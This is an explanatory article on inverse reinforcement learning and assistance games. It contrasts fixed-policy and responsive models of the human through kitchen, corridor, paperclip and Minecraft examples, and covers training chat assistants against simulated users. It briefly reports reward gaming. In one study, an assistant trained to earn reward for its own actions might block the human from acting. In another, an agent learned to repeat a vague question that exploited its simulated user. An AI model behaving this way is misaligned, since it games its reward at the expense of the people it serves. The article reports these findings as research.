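# Fixed policy or responsive agent: how to model the human in inverse reinforcement learning

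## Two ways to model a person whose preferences a robot must learn

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from someone's observed behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that scores what an agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this rule and the agent learns by trial and error to score well. IRL appeals to roboticists because many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to specify, and to AI safety researchers because a capable machine with a badly specified goal can do a lot of harm.

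A robot can infer a person's preferences from her actions only if it assumes something about how preferences produce actions. Suppose a woman puts a slice of bread on the kitchen counter. The robot can take this as evidence that she wants a sandwich only if it has some idea how often she would reach for bread when she wants a sandwich and how often when she wants something else. That idea is a model of the human, and two kinds are in use. In a fixed-policy model, her action probabilities stay the same whatever the robot plans to do. In a Q-value model, she chooses based on what each action will lead to, including how the robot will respond.

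### A kitchen with two cooks

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a cooking task small enough to work through by hand. A woman and a robot make a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. She wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), but she cannot tell the robot which. This represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. On each turn, the woman and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the meal she wants and 0 otherwise.

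The reward parameter $\theta$ specifies what the human wants, which here is a recipe. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot does not. The world state $x$ is what is already on the counter, and both can see it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance "if I want soup and the counter is empty, take each of the three ingredients with probability one third".

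The robot's belief is its probability distribution over reward parameters. It might start at one half for each recipe. After each of her actions, the robot multiplies each recipe's probability by the probability her policy gives that action under that recipe, then rescales the results to sum to one. Ramachandran and Amir put IRL into this Bayesian form in 2007.

A Q-value is the expected total reward from taking an action now, given how everyone will act afterwards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a single agent that takes the action once and then follows a stated policy, so the value is defined only relative to that policy. When a human and a robot cook together, the reward also depends on what the robot does later, and the two models of the human differ on whether she takes the robot's behaviour into account.

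Malik and colleagues first simplify the task by assuming that the woman chooses ingredients based only on her recipe and what is on the counter, without considering what the robot has done or will do. The robot can then treat her as part of the environment. This makes it the sole decision-maker in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state. Here the robot cannot see her recipe and must infer it from her actions. A solution is a conditional plan, written $\sigma = (a_R, v)$, where $a_R$ is the robot's next action and $v$ is a rule for what it will do after each possible human action. For example, the robot might prepare meat now, then add a second slice of bread if she prepares bread, add more tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes, or do nothing if she also prepares meat.

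Solving this POMDP gives the robot's best response to her, which is the policy that gets the most reward given her policy. This approach has also been used on large problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a Minecraft building assistant, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goal structures, by looking for a best response to a fixed human policy learned by imitating people.

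### From inverse reinforcement learning to the assistance game

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, and found far too many. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. To choose among the candidates, they used a heuristic that favours the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. A belief over reward parameters handles the same ambiguity by spreading probability across the candidates.

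Both devices leave the set-up unchanged. As Malik and colleagues describe it, standard IRL treats the robot as a passive observer and the human as an expert who acts in isolation and ignores the robot's need to learn. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues objected to this as a basis for helpful machines. They argued that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it. A sensible person would show the robot where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what a button does. They also pointed out that a robot that adopts the reward function it infers would want coffee for itself.

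Their alternative was a game in which human and robot share one reward function that only the human knows. They called it a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. Much of the later literature, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) included, calls it an assistance game. Formally it is a tuple

$$\langle X, \{A_H, A_R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

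with these components:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | World states, visible to both players | Units of each ingredient prepared so far |
| $A_H$, $A_R$ | Actions open to the human and to the robot | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or nothing |
| $T$ | Probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The counter gains whatever the two prepared |
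| $\Theta$ | Possible reward parameters; only the human sees the true one | Sandwich, soup |
| $R$ | Reward that both players receive, which depends on the state, both actions and $\theta$ | 1 for the right meal, 0 otherwise |
| $P_0$ | Starting distribution over states and reward parameters, known to both | Empty counter, each recipe equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor between 0 and 1: how much later rewards count | 1, if nobody is in a hurry |

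A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards. The order of moves varies between papers. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, both players choose after seeing the current state, whereas *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human move first and the robot see her action before it acts.

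The tuple that defines an assistance game does not specify how the human chooses actions. A researcher can model a human with a fixed policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, or one who plans around the robot, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguished their game from the hidden-goal Markov decision process, an earlier model by Fern and co-workers, because Fern's model treats the human as part of the environment, while theirs treats the human as an actor in a decision problem that both players solve, and only such an actor has a reason to teach the robot. They also proved that a person who anticipates the robot's learning will sometimes do better by abandoning the expert's policy.

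### The distinction in symbols

Malik and colleagues turned this difference into two expressions that a planner can compute with. Under a fixed policy, the human's action $a_H$ has probability

$$P(a_H \mid x, \theta).$$

Under the Q-value model it has probability

$$\pi_H\big(a_H \mid Q_H(s, a_H, \sigma)\big),$$

where $s = (x, \theta)$ is the world state together with the reward parameter, $\sigma$ is the robot's conditional plan, and $\pi_H$ is a rule that turns Q-values into probabilities. A perfectly rational human puts all the probability on the action with the highest Q-value. A Boltzmann-rational human chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{Q-value})$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

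The two models differ in how they treat the part of $\sigma$ that concerns the future. In Malik and colleagues' derivation, even the fixed policy can depend on the robot's current action $a_R$, but it leaves out $v$, the robot's replies to actions the human has not yet taken.

The kitchen example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the woman wants soup and there are two turns. On the first, the robot prepares meat and the woman has to prepare something, acting Boltzmann-rationally with $\beta = 2$. On the second, she makes no mistakes.

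Under the plan above, the robot matches her bread with bread and her tomatoes with tomatoes. If she starts with bread, the robot adds a second slice and the soup can't be completed, so bread has a Q-value of 0. If she starts with tomatoes, the robot adds the second unit and she completes the soup with bread, so tomatoes have a Q-value of 1. Meat has a Q-value of 0 because the pot would then hold too much of it. If the robot instead prepares tomatoes on the second turn whatever she does, bread becomes as good an opening as tomatoes, because she and the robot can then each add one unit of tomatoes.

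Compare a woman who plans as though she had the kitchen to herself and plenty of time. All three ingredients belong in soup, each has the same value to her, and she picks among them at random. The probabilities of her first action are:

| Model of a woman who wants soup | Bread | Tomatoes | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, either robot plan | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Q-value model, robot will match her bread or tomatoes | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
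| Q-value model, robot will prepare tomatoes regardless | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Her taste and her care are the same in the last two rows. Only the robot's plan for the next turn changes, and this makes bread go from an unlikely choice to a likely one.

The choice of model also changes what the robot learns. Suppose the robot intends to match her, considers the two recipes equally likely, and sees her take bread. Under the Q-value model, a woman who wants a sandwich takes bread with probability 0.79 and one who wants soup does so with probability 0.11, so the robot's belief in the sandwich rises from 0.50 to 0.88. Under the fixed policy, the two probabilities are 0.47 and 0.33, and the belief rises only to 0.58.

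The Q-value model allows a stronger inference about the person's preferences, but it requires the stronger assumption that she can foresee what the robot will do. It also makes planning harder. If her policy is fixed, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP, whose rules stay the same whichever plan it considers. Under the Q-value model, her behaviour changes with the robot's plan, so Malik and colleagues needed a modified Bellman update (the step by which planners work backwards from the end of a problem).

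### Rational and irrational humans fit both models

The two models differ in whether the human responds to the robot, not in how rational or noisy the human is. The vocabulary can obscure this, since the most common human in IRL is Boltzmann-rational and so chooses actions by their Q-values. But those Q-values are computed for a problem that does not include the robot.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac set the two side by side. Their "solipsistic" human, the expert of classical IRL, has the policy

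$$\pi(a_H \mid x; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{\text{alone}}(x, a_H; \theta)\big),$$

where $Q_{\text{alone}}$ is the value of the action if she works by herself from start to finish. Their "pedagogic" human has a policy of the same exponential form with the same $\beta$. Her Q-value, however, averages over the ways a robot would respond once it had seen her action and updated its belief $b$, so it depends on $b$ as well:

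$$\pi(a_H \mid x, b; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{\text{with robot}}(x, b, a_H; \theta)\big).$$

The robot's plan cannot change $Q_{\text{alone}}$, so once $\theta$ and $\beta$ are given, the solipsistic human's action probabilities can be tabulated before the robot has made any plan. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues class the "noisily expert" humans of Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL as fixed policies. Raising $\beta$ turns her into a flawless expert who still ignores the robot. A person with a very low $\beta$ may blunder constantly and still fit the Q-value model, provided that how often she blunders depends on how much reward her blunders lose under the robot's plan.

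A learner can infer a person's reward function without assuming that the person follows a fixed policy. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the learner commits to a policy for each episode, and its partner responds either optimally or with a Boltzmann policy. The partner's Q-values depend on the policy the learner has committed to, so when the learner changes its policy, it gets new behaviour to learn from.

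### What stays fixed in a fixed policy

A person with a fixed policy can act with any degree of randomness and can respond to anything the robot has already done, though not to what it only intends to do. "Fixed" therefore doesn't mean that she always does the same thing or ignores the robot. If the robot puts meat on the counter, the state changes, and the probabilities of her next actions may change too. The simulated people in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) work this way. The researchers specify each human model before deployment, and the human and robot then influence each other through the state they share.

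A fixed policy can also depend on past events. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives a robot a set of possible human policies, each of which maps the state, and optionally the history, to action probabilities. It assumes that the person's actual policy stays constant throughout an interaction, although the actions it produces may depend on everything that has happened so far.

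*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses "fixed" in another sense when it criticises earlier work for assuming a human policy "fixed over time". One of the learners it studies does not know at first how rewarding each action is. She makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimates, which approach the truth as she gains experience, so her action probabilities change over time. But the observer only watches, and its intentions do not affect her estimates. Her policy is therefore still fixed in the sense that, given the same experience, she would act with the same probabilities whatever the observer planned.

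The test is whether her action probabilities change when the robot's plan changes but the history so far stays the same. By this test, even a policy designed with a robot in mind is fixed once it is no longer recomputed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, for example, propose a robot that models her as the pedagogic human. Her Q-values do account for a robot, but a simpler one that runs ordinary IRL. Her probabilities therefore depend on the simpler robot's behaviour, and they don't change while the proposed robot computes its own response.

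## Inferring preferences from a fixed human policy

When the human's policy is fixed, the robot can work out what she wants without first deciding what to do about it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a human policy $\pi_H(a_H \mid x, \theta)$, or fit one to data.
2. When she acts, work out how probable that action was under each reward parameter.
3. Multiply the belief in each reward parameter by that probability and rescale (Bayes' rule).
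4. Find the conditional plan with the highest expected reward under the new belief, take its first action, and go back to step 2 when she acts again.

### Updating the belief

Suppose a woman in a corridor is heading for either the study at the left end or the workshop at the right end, and the robot considers the two equally likely. If she wants the study, a step to the left has a Q-value of 1 and a step to the right has a Q-value of 0. If she wants the workshop, it is the other way round. The robot assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$ and that her Q-values take no account of the robot. If she wants the study, she steps left with probability

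$$\frac{e^{2 \times 1}}{e^{2 \times 1} + e^{2 \times 0}} = 0.88,$$

and if she wants the workshop, she does so with probability 0.12.

One step to the left therefore favours the study by $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1, and the robot raises the probability it assigns to the study from 0.50 to 0.88. A second step to the left multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to 54.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.98. If she had turned back instead, the second step would have cancelled the first and returned the probability to 0.50.

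In general, the belief after $t$ actions is

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_0(\theta) \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi_H(a_H^k \mid x^k, \theta),$$

and the robot's plan appears nowhere in the formula. The robot's past actions may have changed the states $x^k$ in which she acted, but they are not themselves evidence about $\theta$. Laidlaw and colleagues use this fact to reduce noise in their Minecraft planner: the assistant chooses from the history alone, so its next action can't tell it anything about the goal that the history hasn't already.

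The inference is only as accurate as the policy assumed in step 1. If the robot assumes $\beta = 5$, a single step to the left gives odds of 148 to 1 and a belief above 0.99, but a woman whose true $\beta$ is 2 will step the wrong way 12% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the update depends on the whole policy the robot assumes, since an action is informative only if she would have been less likely to take it with another goal in mind. A robot that assumes she ignores it will also miss anything she meant to tell it by taking an unusual step.

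### Planning with the human as part of the environment

The robot can now carry her tools to one of the two rooms. It earns 1 for the right room and loses 5 for the wrong one, because she then has to haul everything back. Waiting carries no penalty. After her first step to the left, delivering to the study has an expected reward of $0.88 \times 1 - 0.12 \times 5 = 0.28$.

The robot would do better to wait for one more step. She will go left again with probability $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.79$, and delivering to the study is then worth 0.89. If she turns back, the robot is at even odds and should keep the tools where they are. Waiting is therefore worth $0.79 \times 0.89 = 0.70$. The robot can compute the 0.79 before choosing a plan because its plans for the tools don't affect her probability of going left.

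To a planner, then, she is part of the environment, like a door that sometimes sticks. The only hidden part of the state is $\theta$, which stays constant while she and the robot work. In Malik and colleagues' notation, the value of a conditional plan $\sigma = (a_R, v)$ when the state and reward parameter are $s = (x, \theta)$ is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a_H} P(a_H \mid x, a_R, \theta) \sum_{s'} T(s, a_H, a_R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s').$$

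The robot averages $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ over its belief and picks the plan with the highest average. The rule $v$ affects the value of what follows the human's action but not the probability of that action. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the general result to Shah and co-workers. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) showed that finding a best response to any fixed human policy in an assistance game is equivalent to solving a POMDP with the robot as its only agent, so standard POMDP algorithms apply.

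Assuming a fixed human policy also removes a coordination problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow her half of an optimal pair of policies. There may also be several optimal pairs, and her half of one may not work with the robot's half of another. For example, choosing meat first might mean she wants soup under one pair and a sandwich under another. If her policy is fixed, only the robot's policy has to be chosen, and any best response will do.

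### Common IRL methods as best responses

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that many standard IRL algorithms, though they look quite different, all estimate the hidden part of the state for a robot that is computing a best response to some fixed human policy. These policies are all variations on that of an expert who acts as though no robot existed. They include the policies assumed in Ng and Russell's maximum-margin heuristic, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, and the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and co-workers published in 2008.

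| Method | Human policy it assumes | How it estimates the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin | She always acts optimally | Rule out every reward function under which her behaviour would be suboptimal, then select one of the rest by a margin heuristic |
| Bayesian | She chooses actions by a Boltzmann rule | Put an explicit prior on reward functions and update it |
| Maximum-entropy | She chooses whole trajectories by a Boltzmann rule | Assume a uniform prior over trajectories, which indirectly sets a prior on reward functions |

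One of their examples shows how the robot acts on such an estimate. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to a woman and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The robot starts with a uniform belief over $\theta$ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot works alone and makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose she makes two staples. If the robot assumes that she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, it concludes that $\theta$ is below 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. If it assumes a perfect expert, who makes two staples whenever staples are worth more, it concludes only that $\theta$ is below 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that will get no more evidence does best by maximising reward for the mean $\theta$. Both robots therefore make 90 staples, and expect rewards of 75 and 67.5 respectively. The robot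 that assumes a perfect expert will sometimes be wrong to make 90 staples, because its belief still includes values of $\theta$ just under 1/2, for which 50 of each would be better.

### Hidden goals and early assistants

Because a fixed policy does not depend on the robot, a designer can obtain it before the robot exists. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) takes this approach. In its hidden-goal Markov decision process, an assistant observes the world and the user's actions but not her goal. The user's policy depends on the state and her goal, and it need not be optimal. The paper assumes that she is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs.

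To get a first estimate of the user's policy, they removed the assistant's actions from the environment, computed the Q-values of a user working alone, and applied the Boltzmann rule. They treated the result as a prior worth a certain number of imaginary observations, and added the user's real actions to the count after each task. The assistant could be useful from the first day and still learn her habits, such as which of two equally short routes she prefers.

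A POMDP can be very hard to solve even when the human's policy is known. Fern and colleagues proved that the assistant's problem is PSPACE-complete, even in a deterministic environment. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. However, their proof uses an unusual user who chooses her actions by coin flips, which reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

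Simple rules work well because people usually head towards their goals. In a restricted version of the problem, the user is competent, accepts any help that suits her goal, and loses nothing by refusing other help. The assistant can offer the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals. Each refusal then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so an assistant that starts with $n$ equally likely goals will be refused at most $\log_2 n$ times. With 226 goals, the number of folders in one experiment, the maximum is seven refusals.

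For the general problem, they scored each assistant action $a$ by averaging over goals:

$$H(s, a) = \sum_g P(g)\, Q_g(s, a),$$

where $Q_g$ is the value the action would have if the assistant knew that the goal was $g$. This rule is cheap, but it assumes that all doubt will vanish after the next step. In the corridor example it would put the value of waiting at 1 after every step, so the robot would never deliver the tools. Fern and colleagues could correct for this with a limited search through possible futures. In simulations of one task, the deepest search raised the savings in user actions from 54% to 62% but took about 80 times as long per action. The simulation favoured the search, because the simulated users followed exactly the policy that the assistant had learned.

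They tested their assistants on 12 computer science graduate students and published the results in 2014. In one game, the students crossed a grid to fetch something while the assistant opened doors for them. It saved them 55% of the actions that the best unassisted route would take. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the better of two assistants saved 64%. The third test used 810 real requests to open or save files, with a simulated user. The assistant needed an average of 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 for an existing folder predictor. The improvement came mainly from considering new folders and revising its suggestions when the user ignored them.

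Some students took the same route whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. A fixed policy can also account for the flexible students, because they responded to doors the assistant had already opened.

### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft houses

Fern and colleagues could list all the goals and solve a planning problem for each, but Laidlaw and colleagues had far too many goals to do that. In their task, a human and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human can see the blueprint. On each turn a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. Each correct placement or removal earns the pair 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them 1.

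They compared eight models of the human. They trained two by reinforcement learning to build houses efficiently. One used PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives, with a bonus for randomness that makes the result roughly Boltzmann-rational. The other used AlphaZero, a game-playing algorithm that plans by searching ahead. They trained three more by imitation on 18 recorded games by five people, who played nine of the games alone and nine with an experienced player as assistant. The last three, called piKL models, combine the imitation policies with a search for high-reward actions.

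The table gives each model's cross-entropy with real people's actions. Cross-entropy is higher when the model assigns low probability to what a person did, so lower is better. The final column shows how much of a house each model finished on its own in ten minutes.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | House finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
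| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The two reward-driven models built much faster than people and predicted them badly, which is a problem for the Boltzmann assumption that much of IRL relies on. The imitation models predicted people well but built slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The piKL models built at close to human speed and also predicted people well.

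The table also gives a rough check on whether one can fit a human model without the robot. The imitation model trained only on solo games predicted assisted players almost as well (2.15) as the one trained on assisted games (2.06). People's moves did not change much when they had help, at least in this task and with nine games of each kind.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to train the assistant with PPO against a fixed imitation model of the human, but the assistant contributed nothing to the house. The human model used 200 place-and-break actions working alone and 203 with the assistant. They think the reward was too noisy, because it depended partly on what the human model did, and even a sensible guess about the blueprint would sometimes lose a point. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks loses points, so the assistant learned to place almost none.

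The best PPO variant raised the assistant's share of the house to 7%. It added a training signal for correct blocks and rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. With the second change, the assistant is no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from acting so that it can act instead.

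Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which has to know what will follow each move and how much reward it will bring. An assistant knows neither, because both depend on a goal it cannot see. So they trained a neural network with four outputs:

- a probability for each assistant action
- an estimate of future reward
- a prediction of the blueprint
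- a prediction of the human's next action

The blueprint prediction is a separate distribution over block types at each position. This lets the network represent a belief without listing $10^{400}$ houses.

To choose an action, the planner simulates many possible futures. At each step in a simulation it tries an assistant action, samples a human reply from the network's prediction, works out the resulting state, and estimates the reward as

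$$\hat{R}(h, a_H, a_R) = \sum_\theta R(x, a_H, a_R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history with the new actions and state added. It is the procedure from the start of this section's method, with a learned approximation in place of Bayes' rule. Memory is essential to it. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next, the assistant became useless.

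With the same imitation model that PPO had failed to assist, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well with search switched off after training, so its advantage does not come from extra computation during play. When an assistant was trained with each of the eight human models and tested with all the others, the piKL models produced the best assistants, and the PPO and AlphaZero models produced the worst.

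They then tested AssistanceZero, the assistant they had trained with the last piKL model in the table, on 16 people. Each person built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant that had learned by imitating human helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero scored 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections: when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the other incorrect ones itself. The study is small, but AssistanceZero helped people who were free to anticipate its behavior, even though its training had assumed a fixed human policy.

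### Training assistants against simulated users

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to apply their method to chat. Messages would be the actions, one language model would play a human with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Researchers now train language-model assistants in much this way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) fixes a user policy, which turns a conversational assistance game into a POMDP, and implements that policy by prompting a language model with the user's intent. For realism, the assistant plans with one user model and is tested with another.

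A simulated user responds to what the assistant has said, but its behaviour does not depend on what the assistant is planning. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe the user as the transition function of the assistant's environment, which is the fixed-policy model. To measure how much the choice of simulator matters, they trained copies of a small, three-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator.

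One simulator was a language model prompted to role-play as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. Each simulated user had an intent that was hidden from the assistant. After up to five rounds of conversation, two other language models, which were given the intent, graded the assistant.

Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks such as a blog post or a personal statement. In each of at least five rounds, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The table shows how often people preferred each trained assistant to the one it started from, and the assistants' grades, out of 100, with each simulator.

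| Assistant's training partner | People preferred it to the starting assistant | Grade with role-playing user | Grade with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing user | 51% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuned user | 58% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Training with the role-playing simulated user raised the assistant's grade with that simulator by 20 points but made no detectable difference to real people. The training would have looked successful if Suh and colleagues had tested the assistant only with that simulator, as earlier studies had done. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced an assistant that did well with both simulators and that people preferred.

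Role-playing models make poor stand-ins for users because they are too cooperative and predictable. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) makes the same criticism and introduces UserLM-8b, a model trained specifically to write like a user, who may give little information and phrase requests confusingly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user treated any vague question as a cue to reveal the next part of its hidden goal. The agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything else, which worked well in training but would frustrate other users.

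Suh and colleagues found that using a larger model as the role-player did not significantly improve the resulting assistant. Giving the role-player a personality, such as impatience, helped somewhat. But when they fine-tuned a larger model on human data, the assistant's win rate over its starting point rose from 68% to 75% on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. The fine-tuned user's advantage over the role-player was largest for open-ended work such as creative writing. They found no significant difference for mathematics or coding, where success depends more on getting the right answer than on understanding the user.

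The simulator may also be a useful source of reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that assess each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. Assistants trained on these assessments outperformed those trained on an outside judge's grades and took much less computation to train.

Even an accurate simulator imitates people as they behaved with particular assistants. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from between April 2023 and May 2024. To test whether this mattered, they built a second simulator from conversations with other assistants in a different period. With this simulator as the user, the assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator still scored higher, at 82.8 against 76.8 for the best assistant trained with role-players. But the second simulator's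 policy was also fixed. As training changes how the assistant behaves, real people might change how they write to it, and a simulator that was accurate at the start could become unrealistic. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes.

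## Checking whether the person acts on the robot's future responses

A designer can test which model fits a real person by changing only what the robot will do next and seeing whether she acts differently. If she does, her policy isn't fixed. If she doesn't, that counts against the Q-value model only when the robot's new plan changes how good her options are relative to each other.

Watching a person work with a robot that follows a single plan can't show whether she acts on the robot's future responses, however long the observation lasts. In the kitchen, a woman who wants soup and expects the robot to match her takes tomatoes 79% of the time, but a woman who ignores the robot might also happen to take tomatoes 79% of the time. Whatever a person does under a single robot plan, some fixed policy produces exactly the same frequencies.

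She also has to know that the robot's plan has changed. If a designer quietly reprograms the robot, both models predict that she will carry on as before. She could discover the change by working with the new version for a while, but then the history would differ too. Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison of solo and assisted Minecraft players has this weakness as a test, because an assistant changes the half-built house as well as what will happen to it next. The simplest remedy is to keep the robot's past behavior the same and tell people different things about what it will do next.

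### Why she might make one of each

The office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the robot's plan should matter to the person. She makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she very slightly prefers staples.

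An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth $2 \times 0.51 = 1.02$, because one of each item would be worth only 1. A robot that assumes she is such an expert then infers that $\theta$ is below 1/2 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.90. The two turns together are worth 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the same robot infers that she values the two items equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's.

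The totals for any $\theta$ are:

| She makes | The robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | $2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta) = 92(1-\theta)$ |
| One of each | 50 of each | $1 + 50 = 51$ |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | $2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta$ |

One of each beats two staples when $51 > 92(1-\theta)$, which means that $\theta$ is above 41/92. It beats two paperclips when $51 > 92\theta$, which means that $\theta$ is below 51/92. She should therefore make one of each whenever

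$$\frac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \frac{51}{92},$$

or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554. The expert does so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove their Theorem 3, which concerns games where a robot first learns from a person and then works alone. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathrm{br}(\pi)$ for the best response to a policy $\pi$. A robot that runs IRL plays $\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)$. The theorem states that in some of these games

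$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

A robot's perfect response to an expert can give her a reason to stop acting like one. One example is enough to prove this, and the theorem does not establish how often it happens.

The robot's inference is now wrong. When it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, though $\theta$ could be anywhere in the band. In this game the mistake is harmless, because 50 of each is the robot's best choice for every $\theta$ between 4/9 and 5/9, and the whole band lies inside that range. The mistake would do harm if the robot carried its belief over to another task. It has given every other value of $\theta$ a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise, so no later demonstration could teach it that she slightly prefers staples.

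A robot that knew about the band would remain uncertain about where in it her preference lies. It would still make 50 of each item after seeing her make one of each, and if she made two of the same item, it would still make 90 of that item. These responses are the same as before, so she has no reason to change her policy again, and each policy is now a best response to the other.

The same game can serve as a change-the-plan test. An experimenter can set $\theta$ at 0.49 by paying the participant 49 points for each paperclip and 51 for each staple, and then vary what she expects the robot to do:

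| What she expects the robot to make | Total if she makes two staples | Total if she makes one of each | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples, whatever she makes | 46.92 | 46.90 | Two staples |
| 50 of each, whatever she makes | 51.02 | 51.00 | Two staples |
| Whatever an expert with her demonstration would want | 46.92 | 51.00 | One of each |

People who make mistakes would still show the effect. Suppose a woman is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$. If she takes the robot's plan into account, she makes one of each about a third of the time in the first two rows, where her three options are worth almost the same, and more than 99% of the time in the third row. If she ignores the robot, she makes one of each about a third of the time in every row.

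The choice of $\theta$ matters because the expert and the woman who thinks ahead act differently only when $\theta$ is inside the band. If $\theta$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, it falls inside the band 11% of the time, and her foresight raises the average total only from 69 to 69.27. An experimenter who let people bring their own preferences to this game could easily find no difference between the models, even if everyone were thinking ahead.

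### Demonstrations on a grid

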